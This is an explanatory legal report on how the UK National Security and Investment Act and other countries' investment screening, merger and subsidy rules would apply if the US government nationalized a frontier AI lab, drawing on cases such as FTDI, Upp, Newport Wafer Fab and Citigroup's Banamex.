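The acquirer has the duty to notify, so the US government would have to submit the notice. The lab could not submit a voluntary notice instead, because section 18 does not allow one for a notifiable acquisition. A notifiable acquisition that goes ahead without approval is void under British law.

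### The sector rules in December 2026

The current list of activities dates from 2021 and covers 17 areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, defence, computing hardware and data infrastructure. Its artificial intelligence category covers companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking people, objects or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. A company doing general AI research would probably fall within the category, especially if it trained models to find flaws in software. A British office that only sold subscriptions might not.

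In March 2026 the UK government promised to redraw several of the categories. Its response to a consultation that drew 41 replies, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2026), said the AI category would exclude companies that use ready-made or licensed AI for routine business and concentrate on those that create or modify AI systems. Commentators have called this definition narrower, and for most businesses it is, but it would still cover a frontier lab's research company. If the final text drops the old list of purposes, that company could no longer argue that its work falls outside them. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the response did not promise one.

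The data infrastructure category would expand. The 2021 version depends largely on whether a company handles data for public authorities, while the new one would cover all data centres that a third party operates, along with certain cloud and managed-service providers. The government rejected a minimum size because small sites can be critical and a single buyer might accumulate many of them. If the imaginary joint venture ran a data centre of any size for customers in Britain instead of the EU, a government with a majority stake in the parent would have to notify, because it would count as holding half of the venture, above the 25% threshold.

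A lab that designs its own chips in Britain could also fall under the existing computing hardware category, which the government plans to merge into a broader semiconductor category that includes the design of processors and memory chips.

None of these changes appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. They need secondary legislation, which the Cabinet Office said in July it intended to lay before Parliament. Dechert expected this later in the year, and on 28 September RUSI still described the changes as subject to legislation. It therefore seems that the 2021 definitions would apply to a takeover now.

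The same legislation is supposed to exempt internal reorganizations from mandatory notification. This could matter after a nationalization, because moving the government's shares from the Treasury to a sovereign wealth fund might add a new legal person to the chain of ownership. Without an exemption, the fund might have to notify the UK even though the US government remained in control. It is unclear whether an exemption written for company groups would cover a transfer between two arms of a foreign state.

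### When giving notice is impossible

The US government might try to use the exception in section 6(3), which says an acquisition is not notifiable if giving the compulsory notice "would be impossible" for the person gaining control. A natural example is a shareholder whose stake passes 25% without their action or knowledge, perhaps because the company bought back other people's shares.

A sudden act of Congress fits the exception less naturally. Bills usually take weeks or months to pass, which would give the Treasury time to prepare a notice. The Sanders bill's share tax would leave even more time. Even if Congress passed an emergency law in a day, the exception applies only if giving notice is impossible, and an official could probably do that in an afternoon. Having no time to wait 30 working days for an answer would not be enough. The US government could then be in the worst position,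 having given notice on time but completed the takeover without approval.

The US government would have two better arguments. The first is that notice was legally impossible, if American law forbade officials to reveal the plan before it took effect. A British court might not be persuaded, since the US government had created that obstacle itself and could have told the British government in confidence.

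The other argument depends on how Congress drafted the law. If the statute created a new federal corporation and gave it the lab's shares at the same instant, the corporation could not have sent a notice beforehand. The UK could answer that the United States would also gain control of the British company, through an indirect holding, and that it could have sent its own notice. That answer looks strong, but no court seems to have decided what "impossible" means here.

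The UK government could also act before the question arose. Section 1 lets it call in a takeover when arrangements are "in progress or contemplation", and once it has done so, the acquirer no longer has to notify it. A bill with little support, like the Sanders bill, would hardly justify a call-in, but one that had passed both houses of Congress and was waiting for the President's signature probably would.

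If the US government succeeded under section 6(3), it would not have to notify the UK, and the takeover would not be automatically void for lack of notification. The takeover would still be a trigger event, so the UK could call it in within six months of learning about it. The UK would presumably learn about the nationalization of a major AI lab on the first day, so the six months would start then.

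## Could the UK block or unwind the change of control, and against whom would its orders work?

The UK could probably separate the lab's British company from a parent that the US government had taken over, either by imposing conditions on the company or by forcing its sale. It could not realistically make the US government give up the parent. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives ministers broad powers over conduct in the UK but narrower powers over conduct abroad, and they would struggle to enforce any order against a foreign government.

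### From call-in to decision

The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster decides whether to call in a trigger event. Louise Haigh took the post in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The Investment Security Unit, a Cabinet Office team, gathers the facts and advises the minister.

Ministers can call in a completed event only within six months of becoming aware of it, and generally within five years of the event. The five-year limit does not apply if the acquirer needed approval and went ahead without it.

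The High Court interpreted "aware" in *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025), a dispute over FTDI, a British designer of USB chips with a Chinese-backed owner. It held that the six months start when the Investment Security Unit knows of an event and realizes that it may need investigating, rejecting the government's argument that only the minister's own knowledge counted. An official had seen FTDI's new owner on the company register in 2022, but she was looking into a different possible buyer, so the period did not start then.

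The ruling would matter little for an openly announced nationalization. But if the US government gained control through a secret voting agreement, the UK could still call in the change of control after discovering it years later.

The review begins when ministers give the call-in notice to the acquirer, which here would be the US government. In the FTDI case, officials emailed the notice to the British company on the last permitted day and asked it to forward the notice to its owner. The judges accepted this, so the UK could presumably give the US government notice through the lab's British company.

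Ministers then have 30 working days, which they can extend by 45 if they reasonably believe there is a security risk and need more time. Any further extension requires the acquirer's written agreement. If Washington refused, ministers would have to decide within 75 working days, or about 15 weeks. The clock stops while they wait for information they have formally demanded, but only until the deadline in the demand. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) gives a median of 122 working days from notification to final order, including these pauses.

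Ministers can call in each trigger event only once, unless false or misleading information affected their decision. A clearance is therefore close to permanent, whereas ministers can change a final order later. If they were unsure how the US government would behave, they might prefer a final order with light conditions to a clearance.

### Freezing the position

After a call-in, ministers can make an interim order to prevent or reverse anything that might undermine the review. The order can require or forbid particular acts, appoint someone to run or supervise activities, and forbid recipients to disclose its contents.

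In the FTDI case, an interim order made six months after the call-in barred the company and its owner from steps that might frustrate a final order, and required them to report on their compliance. Ministers would need to act much faster with an AI lab, because an employee with the right access could copy the British company's code or model weights to the United States within hours. If ministers called in the takeover while the bill was waiting for the President's signature, they could make an interim order the same day.

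### What ministers would have to show

Before making a final order, the minister must conclude that a trigger event has probably happened, or is under way or planned, and that it creates a risk to national security. The minister must also reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate.

The risk has to arise from the takeover, which could be hard for the UK to show. If ministers feared that the US government would cut the British armed forces off from the lab's models, the lab would argue that the takeover had added nothing, because the US could already do that with an export restriction like the June 2026 one on Anthropic. The UK could reply that a government running the company can cut off a customer without publishing a rule, and can also see the British company's research and its customers' data.

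Ministers would not need proof that Washington intended harm. They forced the sale of Upp, a broadband company, because its ultimate owners, who were Russian, were vulnerable to pressure from the Russian state. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) quotes the trial judge's holding that ministers could consider deceit and manipulation as well as influence through formal company structures. The same legal test would apply to the United States, but making such a finding about an ally would be much harder politically for a British minister.

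### Who has to obey

A final order can contain the same kinds of terms as an interim order, including an appointed supervisor. But under sections 25(5) and 26(6) of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, interim and final orders can control conduct outside the UK only if the person is:

- a UK national;
- an individual who ordinarily lives in the UK;
- a company or other body formed under UK law;
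- a person carrying on business in the UK.

An order could clearly bind the lab's British company, so ministers could forbid it to send code to Virginia or anywhere else. They could also bind its British directors, wherever they live, and its American staff in London.

Whether the American parent carries on business in the UK depends on how it sells to British customers. It does if it signs contracts from its own London office, but the answer is less certain if it sells subscriptions online from the United States. The Act defines "business" broadly enough to cover almost any paid service, but the business must also be "in the United Kingdom". Section 7, which defines the foreign companies the UK can review, separately covers those that supply "persons in the United Kingdom". Section 26(6) has no such wording, which suggests that selling to British customers from abroad is not enough.

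Owning a British subsidiary is probably not enough either. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *KBR v. Serious Fraud Office* (2021) concerned an American parent that had British subsidiaries but had never carried on business in the UK itself. The UK might therefore be able to review the takeover of a lab's parent but have no power over what the parent does in America.

The US government is an even harder case. It charges for visas in London and sells goods in shops on its British air bases, so a lawyer could argue that it carries on business in the UK. A court would probably reject the argument, because ministers can control any of a person's conduct abroad once that person carries on business in the UK. Visa fees and shop sales would then give them power over how the US Treasury votes its shares in Delaware. The argument would be stronger if Congress moved the lab into a federal agency that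 then sold AI services from a British office.

These limits do not apply to conduct inside the UK, where an order can bind anyone. For example, ministers could forbid American officials to enter the British company's offices. It is less clear whether an engineer in Virginia who logs in to a British server is acting in the UK, so ministers would do better to order the British company or its data centre to shut off the engineer's access.

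The power to demand information extends further than the power to give orders. The acquirer of a UK company must answer such a demand even if it is abroad and does no business in the UK. As written, this power would let ministers ask the US government what it planned to do with the British company, even if they could not give it orders about the parent.

State immunity would be a further obstacle. Section 48 lets ministers ask a court for an injunction against someone outside the UK who disobeys an order. But under the State Immunity Act 1978, British courts cannot grant an injunction against a foreign state without its written consent. The 2021 Act does not mention immunity, and a court would probably expect explicit wording before treating it as an exception. A nationalized lab that remained a separate company would have much less protection.

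### Why a void takeover might still stand

Under section 13, a notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void. For the imaginary lab, that acquisition would probably be the US government gaining control of the British company through its Delaware parent. But the parent would still own every share in the British company, so a British court would have no transfer in Britain to cancel.

The nationalization would transfer shares in the US parent. An American court would apply the act of Congress and treat the US Treasury as their owner, whatever the British statute provided. An English court would normally accept the Treasury's ownership too. Section 13 could lead it to decide otherwise if the parent itself carried on listed activities in the UK, but that decision would not change the Delaware share register.

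The takeover's uncertain status could still leave the British company's directors unsure whether they could take instructions from a parent whose board the US government had elected, and a bank might hesitate to lend. An English court would have to decide whether section 13 deprives that board of its authority over the British company, and no court seems to have ruled on this.

Ministers can remove the doubt through retrospective validation, which treats the acquisition as if they had approved it in time. Anyone materially affected may apply, including the British company and perhaps its lenders. Ministers have 30 working days from accepting the application to validate the acquisition or call it in. Even if nobody applies, they must do one or the other within six months of learning about the acquisition. If they call it in and make a final order, the acquisition becomes valid to the extent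 that it complies with the order.

The UK could offer to validate the takeover in return for conditions on the British company. Two of the nine final orders in 2025–26 arose from applications for retrospective validation, according to Clifford Chance.

### Fines and prosecution

Completing a notifiable acquisition without approval is an offence unless the acquirer has a reasonable excuse, and so is disobeying an order. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. Ministers can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For disobeying an order, they can add a daily fine of up to £200,000 or 0.1% of turnover, whichever is higher. A lab with annual worldwide turnover of £40 billion that disobeyed an order could be fined up to £2 billion, plus up to £40 million a day.

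The lab would not normally be liable for a failure to notify, because the person who gains control commits the offence. That would be the US government, and its maximum fine would be £10 million if it did not count as a business.

The Act does not address whether ministers can fine a foreign state. They might send the US government a penalty notice, but they would have to collect an unpaid penalty as if a court had ordered it, and the usual protections for state property would then apply. Prosecution looks even less realistic, because foreign states are generally immune from criminal proceedings, and American officials carrying out an act of Congress would probably be immune for their official acts too.

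The British company's directors would face the greatest risk. If the company disobeyed an order with a director's consent or because of a director's neglect, the director would also be guilty of an offence. A director in London who received conflicting instructions from the US Treasury and a British minister would therefore have a strong personal reason to obey the minister.

Ministers have rarely needed to punish anyone for completing a deal without approval. In 2025–26 the Investment Security Unit found 42 potential cases. Ministers imposed no fines, but required assurances that the companies had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

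### How often the UK intervenes

The UK received 1,324 notifications in 2025–26 and called in 60 acquisitions, including six that nobody had notified. It cleared most of the cases it examined in full. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) reports 44 decisions to take no further action and nine final orders. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports 17 final orders the year before.

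Eight of the nine orders allowed the acquisition with conditions, and one blocked it. Two orders involved acquirers linked to the United States, three to China and five to the UK. Some acquirers were linked to more than one country.

American buyers have therefore had to accept conditions, though an outright block of one would be unusual. The UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), which it keeps up to date, lists an order on the American firm IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics, a British quantum-computing company. The 2024 order on TransDigm's purchase of Iceman Holdco is a closer parallel to a nationalized lab, because one American company was buying another. Ministers evidently do not assume that a change from one American owner to another is harmless. But both buyers were private companies, and each needed British approval for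 commercial reasons that would not apply to Congress.

### Three forced sales

The UK has also ordered owners to sell companies they had already bought. The first major case was Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, raised its stake from 14% to 100%. In November 2022 the minister ordered it to sell at least 86%. Nexperia challenged the order in court, but sold the factory to the American chipmaker Vishay for $177 million before a court ruled. The UK then made another final order covering Vishay's purchase.

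The investment group LetterOne bought Upp in January 2021 as an inactive shell for £100 and invested £143.7 million in building a broadband network. Before the purchase, an official told LetterOne that she "could not imagine" the minister calling in the deal for review. The minister did so in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ordered a sale that December. Informal reassurance from UK officials would be of similarly little use to the US government, since only a formal clearance limits what ministers can do later.

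By August 2023 LetterOne had one viable offer left for Upp, from Virgin Media O2, which bought the company the next month. LetterOne argued that buyers had bid low because they knew it had to sell, and it claimed the shortfall from the UK government under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in November 2025. Paul, Weiss' *UK court rules no right to fair value compensation* explains that the court held the sale proceeds to be proportionate compensation. CMS's *UK Court of Appeal rules no right to full compensation* adds that Parliament had left financial help to the government's discretion.

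The Supreme Court may overturn that ruling. It heard LetterOne's appeal on 10 November 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of L1T FM Holdings UK Limited and another)* (2026), and had not published a judgment by late November. If LetterOne wins, a forced sale of an AI lab's British company could become expensive for the UK. For example, if the company was worth £2 billion but sold for only £1.4 billion, the parent might claim the £600 million difference. A nationalized parent could have trouble bringing that claim, however, because the convention protects private parties but covers state-owned companies only if they are sufficiently independent of their government.

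FTDI's owner challenged the requirement to sell. It had bought 80.2% of the company in December 2021, for a reported $414 million. In November 2024 the minister ordered it to sell the whole stake, because the owner's Chinese state-backed controller might use FTDI's products to disrupt critical infrastructure. Officials from other departments broadly agreed, but the UK Treasury dissented. The owner asked for temporary relief before the full hearing, and the judges refused. This was the first such application under the Act, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Divisional Court considers interim relief for first time* (2025).

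The owner lost the full case in July 2025. The High Court accepted that conditions on FTDI's management would have reduced the risk, but gave great weight to the minister's view that only a sale would reduce it enough. The court found the order's stated reasons too formulaic to satisfy the Act, but let the order stand because the minister's papers contained proper reasons. It heard some evidence in secret, without the owner or its lawyers. A lab challenging a final order would normally have 28 days to file its claim. It would have to persuade judges who defer heavily to ministers on security, and it might never see the main evidence against it.

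In both the Upp and FTDI cases, ministers addressed the order to a UK-registered holding company that owned the shares, so they did not have to compel anyone in Luxembourg or China to sell. The imaginary lab's parent is a Delaware company that directly owns the shares in its British subsidiary. If the parent carries on business in the UK, ministers could order it to sell, and if it refused, the High Court could have someone else sign the transfer. If the parent does not do business there, ministers would have to argue that transferring shares in a British company is conduct in the UK.

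### What the UK could order for the British company

Conditions on the British company would be the most realistic result, because the UK can enforce orders against it and usually prefers imposing conditions to blocking a deal. Typical conditions include information-security controls and limits on transferring intellectual property or data (Katten, 2026). The table adapts the main options to the imaginary lab.

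| Order | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced data and code | Keep British data, research code and any model weights in the UK, with access keys that only approved staff hold | Washington may already have copies |
| UK-approved board | Accept only directors whom ministers have approved | The parent still controls the money |
| Bar on transfers to the parent | Send no research, code or customer data to the parent without consent | The parent may stop paying for research it cannot use |
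| Sale | Transfer the company to an approved buyer | The parent may be out of reach, and may keep the technology |

The ring-fence should come first because it protects whatever has not yet left the country. Ministers could appoint a supervisor to check the access logs, much as the FTDI order provided for a monitoring trustee. But the ring-fence would protect only a British company's own research and data if the company studies the parent's models by connecting to servers in Virginia.

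A UK-approved board would keep US government nominees out of the British company. As sole shareholder, the parent could normally replace the directors, so the order would have to bar the company from acting on any appointment ministers had not approved. Ministers could also require safeguards like the special share that has kept Koza Ltd's Turkish parent off its board.

A bar on transfers would go further and might leave the company unable to operate. Research subsidiaries often depend on fees from their parent, which owns the results. If the parent stopped paying, the British company could run out of money within months. Section 30 lets ministers support a company financially after a final order, with the UK Treasury's consent. They must report to the House of Commons once the total reaches £100 million in a year. Ministers might instead allow transfers case by case, for example letting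 the company share safety research but not its work for the British armed forces.

A sale would end Washington's control of the British company. Ministers could use terms like those in the Upp order, which set criteria for acceptable buyers and gave the owner nine months from approval of its disposal plan to make all reasonable efforts to sell. But the buyer would get only what the British company owned. If the parent held the rights to the models and refused to license them, or if American export rules barred it from licensing them, the buyer would be paying mainly for a team of researchers, who could resign.

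## How do other countries' screening rules treat an investor that becomes state-owned?

Screening laws broadly either focus on changes of control or treat foreign governments more strictly than private buyers. Germany, France and Norway mainly ask whether control of a company has changed, and consider government ownership only when they judge how risky the change is. The UK applies the same tests to private buyers and foreign governments. Australia has a separate category for foreign government investors, with lower thresholds, and Canada and Japan also have special rules for them.

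German officials would review the nationalization of an AI lab once, and could clear, restrict or prohibit it. In Australia, the lab would also become a foreign government investor, so it would need approval for later purchases that a private American company could make freely.

### The EU's new regulation

Each EU country screens investments under its own law, and the EU sets common rules. The newest of these, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), entered into force on 16 July 2026, but its main requirements apply only from 17 January 2028 and won't cover investments completed by then. A US takeover in 2027 would therefore come under existing national laws and a weaker EU regulation from 2019. Some countries may tighten their laws early, since Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026) report that several are already adapting them.

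From 2028, every EU country must require approval before a foreign investor gains a real say in the management of a company in certain fields. The AI category covers companies that research or develop either of these:

- general-purpose models "with systemic risk", or systems based on them;
- general-purpose models suitable for developing space or defence applications, or systems based on them.

The first phrase comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A frontier lab's European research company would almost certainly be covered, though a sales office might not be. The semiconductor category is wider, from chip design and design software to manufacturing equipment and materials. A data-centre company needs approval under the EU minimum only if its host country has assessed it as critical, so the imaginary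 lab's joint venture might not need it. Countries may require approval in more cases than the minimum does.

Nationalizing an American parent would less clearly count as a "foreign investment" in its European subsidiary. The definition requires an investor that "makes capital available" for business in an EU country, and the US Treasury would send no capital to Europe if it paid shareholders in California. But the definition covers investments "of any kind", and the preamble refers to investors that are state bodies. Under the preamble, the exemption for internal reorganizations also doesn't apply when a new foreign investor gains control of a company that directly or indirectly owns the European one. A court would probably read the definition broadly, because otherwise a foreign government could avoid screening of a European chip designer by buying the designer's American parent.

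Under the regulation, government control of an investor brings more countries into the review but does not lower any threshold. If a foreign government controls the investor and the target company is in a listed field, the host country must notify the other EU countries and the European Commission within 15 days of the filing. The host country must consider any comments they make, but it makes the decision itself. A government can control an investor through significant funding, special rights or directors it appoints, and the preamble mentions golden shares. A 50% US government stake with board seats would probably count as control, while a passive 5% stake probably would not.

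Officials must then consider whether the investor is likely to pursue its government's policy aims, including by coercing an EU country, and whether the investor's home law forces it to share information with intelligence agencies without due process. Screening rules may not discriminate between foreign countries, which would make it difficult to exempt the United States for being an ally.

If an investor completes a deal without seeking required approval, the host country must be able to review the deal for at least 24 months after completion. For deals that need no prior approval, that window must be between 15 months and five years. A country may prohibit or unwind an investment only if milder measures would be inadequate. These include changing the company's governance, limiting the investor's votes, restricting access to technology and requiring the company to keep certain data in the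 EU.

These rules will matter in Ireland, where OpenAI and Anthropic have European subsidiaries. Ireland has had a screening law since January 2025, and Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) says the EU regulation is likely to have important implications for that law. A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026) says national differences will remain substantial even after 2028.

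### Germany

A non-EU buyer needs German approval to acquire 10% of the votes in a company that runs critical infrastructure, or 20% in one that works on certain sensitive technologies. The Ministry for Economic Affairs can also review acquisitions of 25% or more in any other German company. The AI entry on the technology list covers only products that could be used to carry out cyberattacks automatically, impersonate people to spread disinformation, or analyse speech or movements for surveillance. A lab whose models can break into computer systems would struggle to argue that the entry doesn't cover it.

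Germany is stricter than the UK about indirect holdings. An investor that holds at least the relevant percentage of a parent counts as holding all the parent's votes in the German company. Suppose the imaginary joint venture is in Germany and the US government takes exactly 50% of the American parent. Under German law, the government would count as holding the parent's entire 50% of the venture, but under the UK Act it might count as holding none of it, because 50% of the parent is not a majority. A 25% stake in the parent would also be enough in Germany, but a 5% stake would not.

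Government ownership does not change these percentages, but the ministry may consider it as one factor when deciding whether an acquisition threatens public order or security.

A nationalization by statute fits the German procedure badly. The duty to notify arises when the parties sign a purchase contract, and the ministry's deadlines run from that contract. If Congress transferred the shares, there would be no contract, so the US government could argue that it had nothing to notify. The ministry could reply that it can review an acquisition however it happens, and that the missing contract affects only the deadlines. The ministry's argument seems stronger, because the purpose of the law is to control who holds the votes, but the US government would have a real argument about timing.

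The ministry can prohibit a deal after completion. It can then bar the owner from voting its shares, or appoint a trustee to reverse the acquisition. In 2022 it prohibited the Chinese company Aeonmed from acquiring Heyer Medical, a German ventilator maker, although Aeonmed had already taken over the business. A Berlin court annulled the prohibition the next year on procedural grounds.

### France

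France requires approval when a foreign investor gains control of a French company in a sensitive field. Investors from outside the EU and its close partners also need approval to cross 25% of the votes, or 10% if the company is listed on a stock exchange. AI and semiconductors are on France's list of critical technologies, and a company that researches them falls under these rules if the research is meant for use in a sensitive activity, such as defence or running essential infrastructure.

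France also looks up the chain of ownership and counts everyone who controls the direct investor as an investor. The French definition of control would help France screen a 50% stake held by the US government. Under the commercial code, a shareholder with more than 40% of the votes is presumed to have control if nobody else has more. If the rest of the parent's shares were spread among many investors, the US government would be presumed to control the parent at 50%, and therefore its French subsidiary. The lab could try to rebut that presumption if it had a separate class of stock for electing directors.

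The French government used its screening powers to block an indirect change of control in 2023. Flowserve, a Texas company, had agreed to buy Velan, a Canadian valve maker, for about $245 million. Velan owned two French companies that supplied parts for nuclear equipment, including naval reactors. France refused approval, and the whole deal collapsed.

The refusal was effective because Flowserve and Velan had made French approval a condition of their contract. Congress would be unlikely to make a nationalization conditional on French approval, so France would have to rely on its powers over the French company. If an investor proceeds without approval, the minister can suspend its voting rights in the French company, stop it from receiving dividends and order it to restore the previous situation. The investment contract is also void, but as in Germany, there might be no contract to void in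 a nationalization. Links to a foreign government do not lower the French thresholds, though the minister may consider them when deciding whether to refuse.

### Australia, Canada, Japan and Norway

The table compares four other countries. It describes their general rules, and special rules for sectors such as telecoms or defence may be stricter.

| Country | Does a change at the American parent count? | Does government ownership change the rules? | Can a completed deal be undone? |
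|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, through holdings of 20% or more at each level | Yes; approval is generally needed from 10%, whatever the price | Yes; the Treasurer can order a sale |
| Canada | Yes for security reviews; usually no for economic reviews | Yes; the threshold for economic review is lower | Yes; the cabinet can order a sale |
| Japan | Generally no | Yes; most government investors cannot use the exemptions from prior notice | Yes, mainly if the investor broke the notification rules |
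| Norway | Unclear under the ownership rules, but a general security power could apply | No separate threshold | Probably, under the general power |

In Australia, a company becomes a foreign government investor if one foreign government holds 20% or more of it. The US government's 9.9% stake in Intel is well below that threshold. An AI lab half-owned by the US government would qualify, so it would need approval to start a new Australian business or to buy 10% of even a tiny Australian start-up. The takeover itself could also need approval, although Australia exempts some foreign groups whose Australian business is small.

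Canada defines a state-owned enterprise more loosely, as one that a foreign government controls or *influences*, directly or indirectly. A minority stake might therefore be enough, as might a broad operating order that involved no shares, though Canadian officials would probably hesitate to treat every closely regulated American company as state-owned. In 2025, a private American buyer making a direct purchase faced an economic review only if the Canadian company was worth more than C$2.079 billion. For a state-owned buyer, the threshold was C$551 million in assets. The takeover of an American parent would usually avoid the economic review because it is indirect, so the lower threshold would mostly affect what the lab bought afterwards. Canada's security review, however, has no minimum value and covers indirect takeovers.

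Japan has a larger gap because its foreign exchange law focuses on foreign investors that acquire shares in Japanese companies, so a change in who owns the American parent generally requires no filing. If the US government took over OpenAI, OpenAI would still hold the same half of its venture with SoftBank. In 2025, Japan began considering whether to extend the law to indirect acquisitions. For new investments, however, a nationalized lab would lose exemptions that let many private investors skip prior notice.

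Norway's Security Act applies its ownership rules only to companies that the government has placed under the act because they matter to national security. However, the cabinet can also stop any activity that threatens national security. In 2021 it used that power to stop Rolls-Royce from selling Bergen Engines, which serviced engines for the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled buyer. The cabinet could presumably use the same power on a nationalized lab's Norwegian company, but it would need a much stronger reason to act against the United States, Norway's main military ally.

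### Citigroup and Banamex

The closest precedent for a US nationalization conflicting with foreign ownership rules comes from banking. Citigroup had owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks, since 2001. During the financial crisis, the US government invested $45 billion in Citigroup, and in early 2009 it agreed to convert $25 billion of preferred shares into common stock. Euromoney's *Mexico* put the resulting stake at 36%. Resendiz Wong Abogados' *Could Citi Lose Its Mexican Bank?* (2015) gives 34%, roughly the government's share once the conversion was complete.

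Article 13 of Mexico's banking law barred foreign legal persons "that exercise functions of authority" from holding any part of a commercial bank's capital "in any form". *Estudio exegético* (Cárdenas Cortés, 2010), a Mexican law thesis, traces the ban to 1990, when Mexico first let foreigners buy limited stakes in its banks but excluded governments. The words "in any form" were added in 1995. The ban had no minimum percentage, so even a non-controlling US government stake in Citigroup could cause a problem.

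The finance ministry gave its answer in a press release on 19 March 2009. It made four arguments that the American rescue was lawful:

- **Emergency.** Legislators had written the ban long before the crisis and had not considered foreign rescues or majority foreign ownership of banks.
- **Treaties.** Mexico's free trade agreements let governments take reasonable measures to protect their financial systems, and treaties outrank ordinary laws.
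- **Direct purchases.** The penalty in the related law on financial groups, a forced sale of the shares, applied only to someone who bought shares in the Mexican group directly. The US government had bought shares in the American parent.
- **Subsidiaries.** Since 1993, banks from Mexico's trade partners had come under special ownership rules, which did not repeat the ban.

The third argument would be the most useful to a nationalized AI lab because it depends on the chain of ownership. But Miguel Ángel Granados Chapa, a newspaper columnist, pointed out that the ban covered participation in any form and that other parts of the law on financial groups recognized indirect acquisitions. Cárdenas Cortés recounts that a former finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, and his former deputy called the release "legally weak, inconsistent and fallacious".

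The ministry weakened its case by proposing to change the law. The Associated Press's *Mexico Treasury Seeks Measure Favoring Citigroup* (2009) reported that the ministry had confirmed the ban and would ask for an emergency exception. Under the proposal, a bank that still had a foreign government among its owners after three years would have to list at least 25% of its capital on the Mexican stock exchange, and more than half after another three years. Critics noted that no existing law contained these deadlines.

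The Mexican Senate asked whether the press release was the government's official interpretation, and in September the ministry confirmed that it was. The banking law, as published by the Government of Mexico, let the ministry interpret it for administrative purposes. In October 2009 the Senate voted to challenge the interpretation in the Supreme Court, naming the president, the finance minister, the banking regulator and the central bank as defendants. The court accepted the case in November. RTTNews, citing the *FT*, reported that Citigroup could be forced to sell Banamex.

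The challenge was still pending in October 2010. That December the US Treasury sold its last common shares in Citigroup, which removed the practical conflict, and Citigroup kept Banamex. The Mexican Congress then settled the legal question for future cases. Since January 2014, Article 13 has barred foreign governments from holding bank shares directly or indirectly, with three exceptions:

- The holding results from a temporary measure such as a financial rescue.
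- A government fund or similar body gains control with the regulator's approval, has no governmental authority, and makes its decisions independently of its government.
- The holding is indirect and gives the government no control.

The US government's stake in Citigroup would have qualified under the first exception and probably the third, but a permanent nationalization of a whole company would not qualify under either.

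Mexico's government never tried to make Citigroup sell Banamex, even though the text of the ban favoured a sale. It had good reasons to be lenient, since American money was protecting a bank that many Mexicans used, and the US government was expected to give up its stake. A country where a nationalized AI lab operates might see fewer benefits in a permanent takeover. The dispute also suggests that a host government's decision may not be final. If a British or German minister found a convenient reason to leave a nationalized lab alone, domestic opponents might ask a court to overrule the minister, although not every country gives its parliament the right to sue.

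### When a state takeover counts as a merger

A government takeover can also require approval under competition law, which is separate from security screening. Under the EU Merger Regulation, a concentration occurs when someone gains lasting control of a company by buying shares, by contract "or by any other means". That last phrase is broad enough to cover a compulsory taking.

The European Commission applied the regulation to a nationalization in 2009, when Germany was rescuing Hypo Real Estate, a Munich property lender, through its bank rescue fund, SoFFin. Parliament passed a law that allowed the state to expropriate the shareholders, but SoFFin gained control without using it. SoFFin made a public offer for the shares, raised its stake to 90% by buying newly issued shares, and then forced out the remaining owners. The Commission had treated the rescue as a merger and cleared it in May,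 before SoFFin took control, finding no competition problem.

Nationalizing an AI lab could count as a concentration under EU merger law if the US government took 50% of the votes, because the law treats a lasting power to block a company's strategic decisions as control. But the Commission can review a merger only if the companies are large enough, and the main test requires at least two of them to each have EU sales above €250 million. A frontier lab might easily meet that threshold, but it is unclear what would count as the US government's sales. The government earns billions of dollars from selling weapons to European governments, and a court would have to decide whether that is business turnover or diplomacy. If it is not turnover, the merger rules might not apply.

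The European Commission would ask whether the takeover reduced competition. If the US government owned no other AI company, the Commission would have little reason to object. It would have more reason if the government took control of several labs, because competitors would then have the same owner. The Commission would have to decide whether each lab still made its own commercial decisions. If one federal body set prices or divided up customers for all of them, the Commission could prohibit the combination or require changes.

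### Foreign subsidies and Intel's warning

The EU can also examine takeovers that involve foreign government money. Under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the parties must notify a concentration if two conditions are met:

- The company being acquired is established in the EU and has EU sales of at least €500 million.
- The parties have together received more than €50 million in financial contributions from non-EU governments in the past three years.

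Financial contributions include ordinary payments for goods and services, so a lab with large federal contracts might already exceed €50 million. A group with an EU subsidiary should count as "established" there. The Commission can also open investigations on its own initiative, including into deals that did not require notification.

A deal can require notification without involving a harmful subsidy. If the US government paid a lab's owners $1 trillion for their shares, the money would go to the owners, not the lab. The share tax in the Sanders bill would give the lab nothing either. The problem would come from later support that helped the lab compete, such as a cheap federal loan or a promise to cover its computing commitments. Unlimited guarantees are among the subsidies that the regulation treats as most likely to distort competition.

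When the Emirati telecoms group e& bought part of the Czech group PPF's telecoms business, the European Commission found that e& had an unlimited state guarantee. The Commission approved the purchase in 2024 after e& agreed to change its articles of association so that ordinary bankruptcy law would apply to it. The Commission also limited e&'s financing of the acquired company's activities in the EU. A nationalized lab could expect similar conditions if it bought a European company. If Congress made the lab part of a government department, removing the lab's state guarantee might be impossible, because a department cannot go bankrupt in the ordinary way.

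In 2025, Intel warned investors about foreign subsidy laws but did not name a country or explain how the rules might apply. The US government's stake did not obviously make the subsidy problem worse, because Intel gave up shares for grants it was already due, which made the aid less generous.

Intel also warned investors that other governments might ask to convert their own grants to Intel into shares, or refuse it new grants. It said that the US stake might make other companies less willing to do strategic deals with it, and that foreign governments, customers and suppliers might react badly. These effects could occur without a change of control or a screening decision. For example, a country could choose a different company for its next subsidized data centre.

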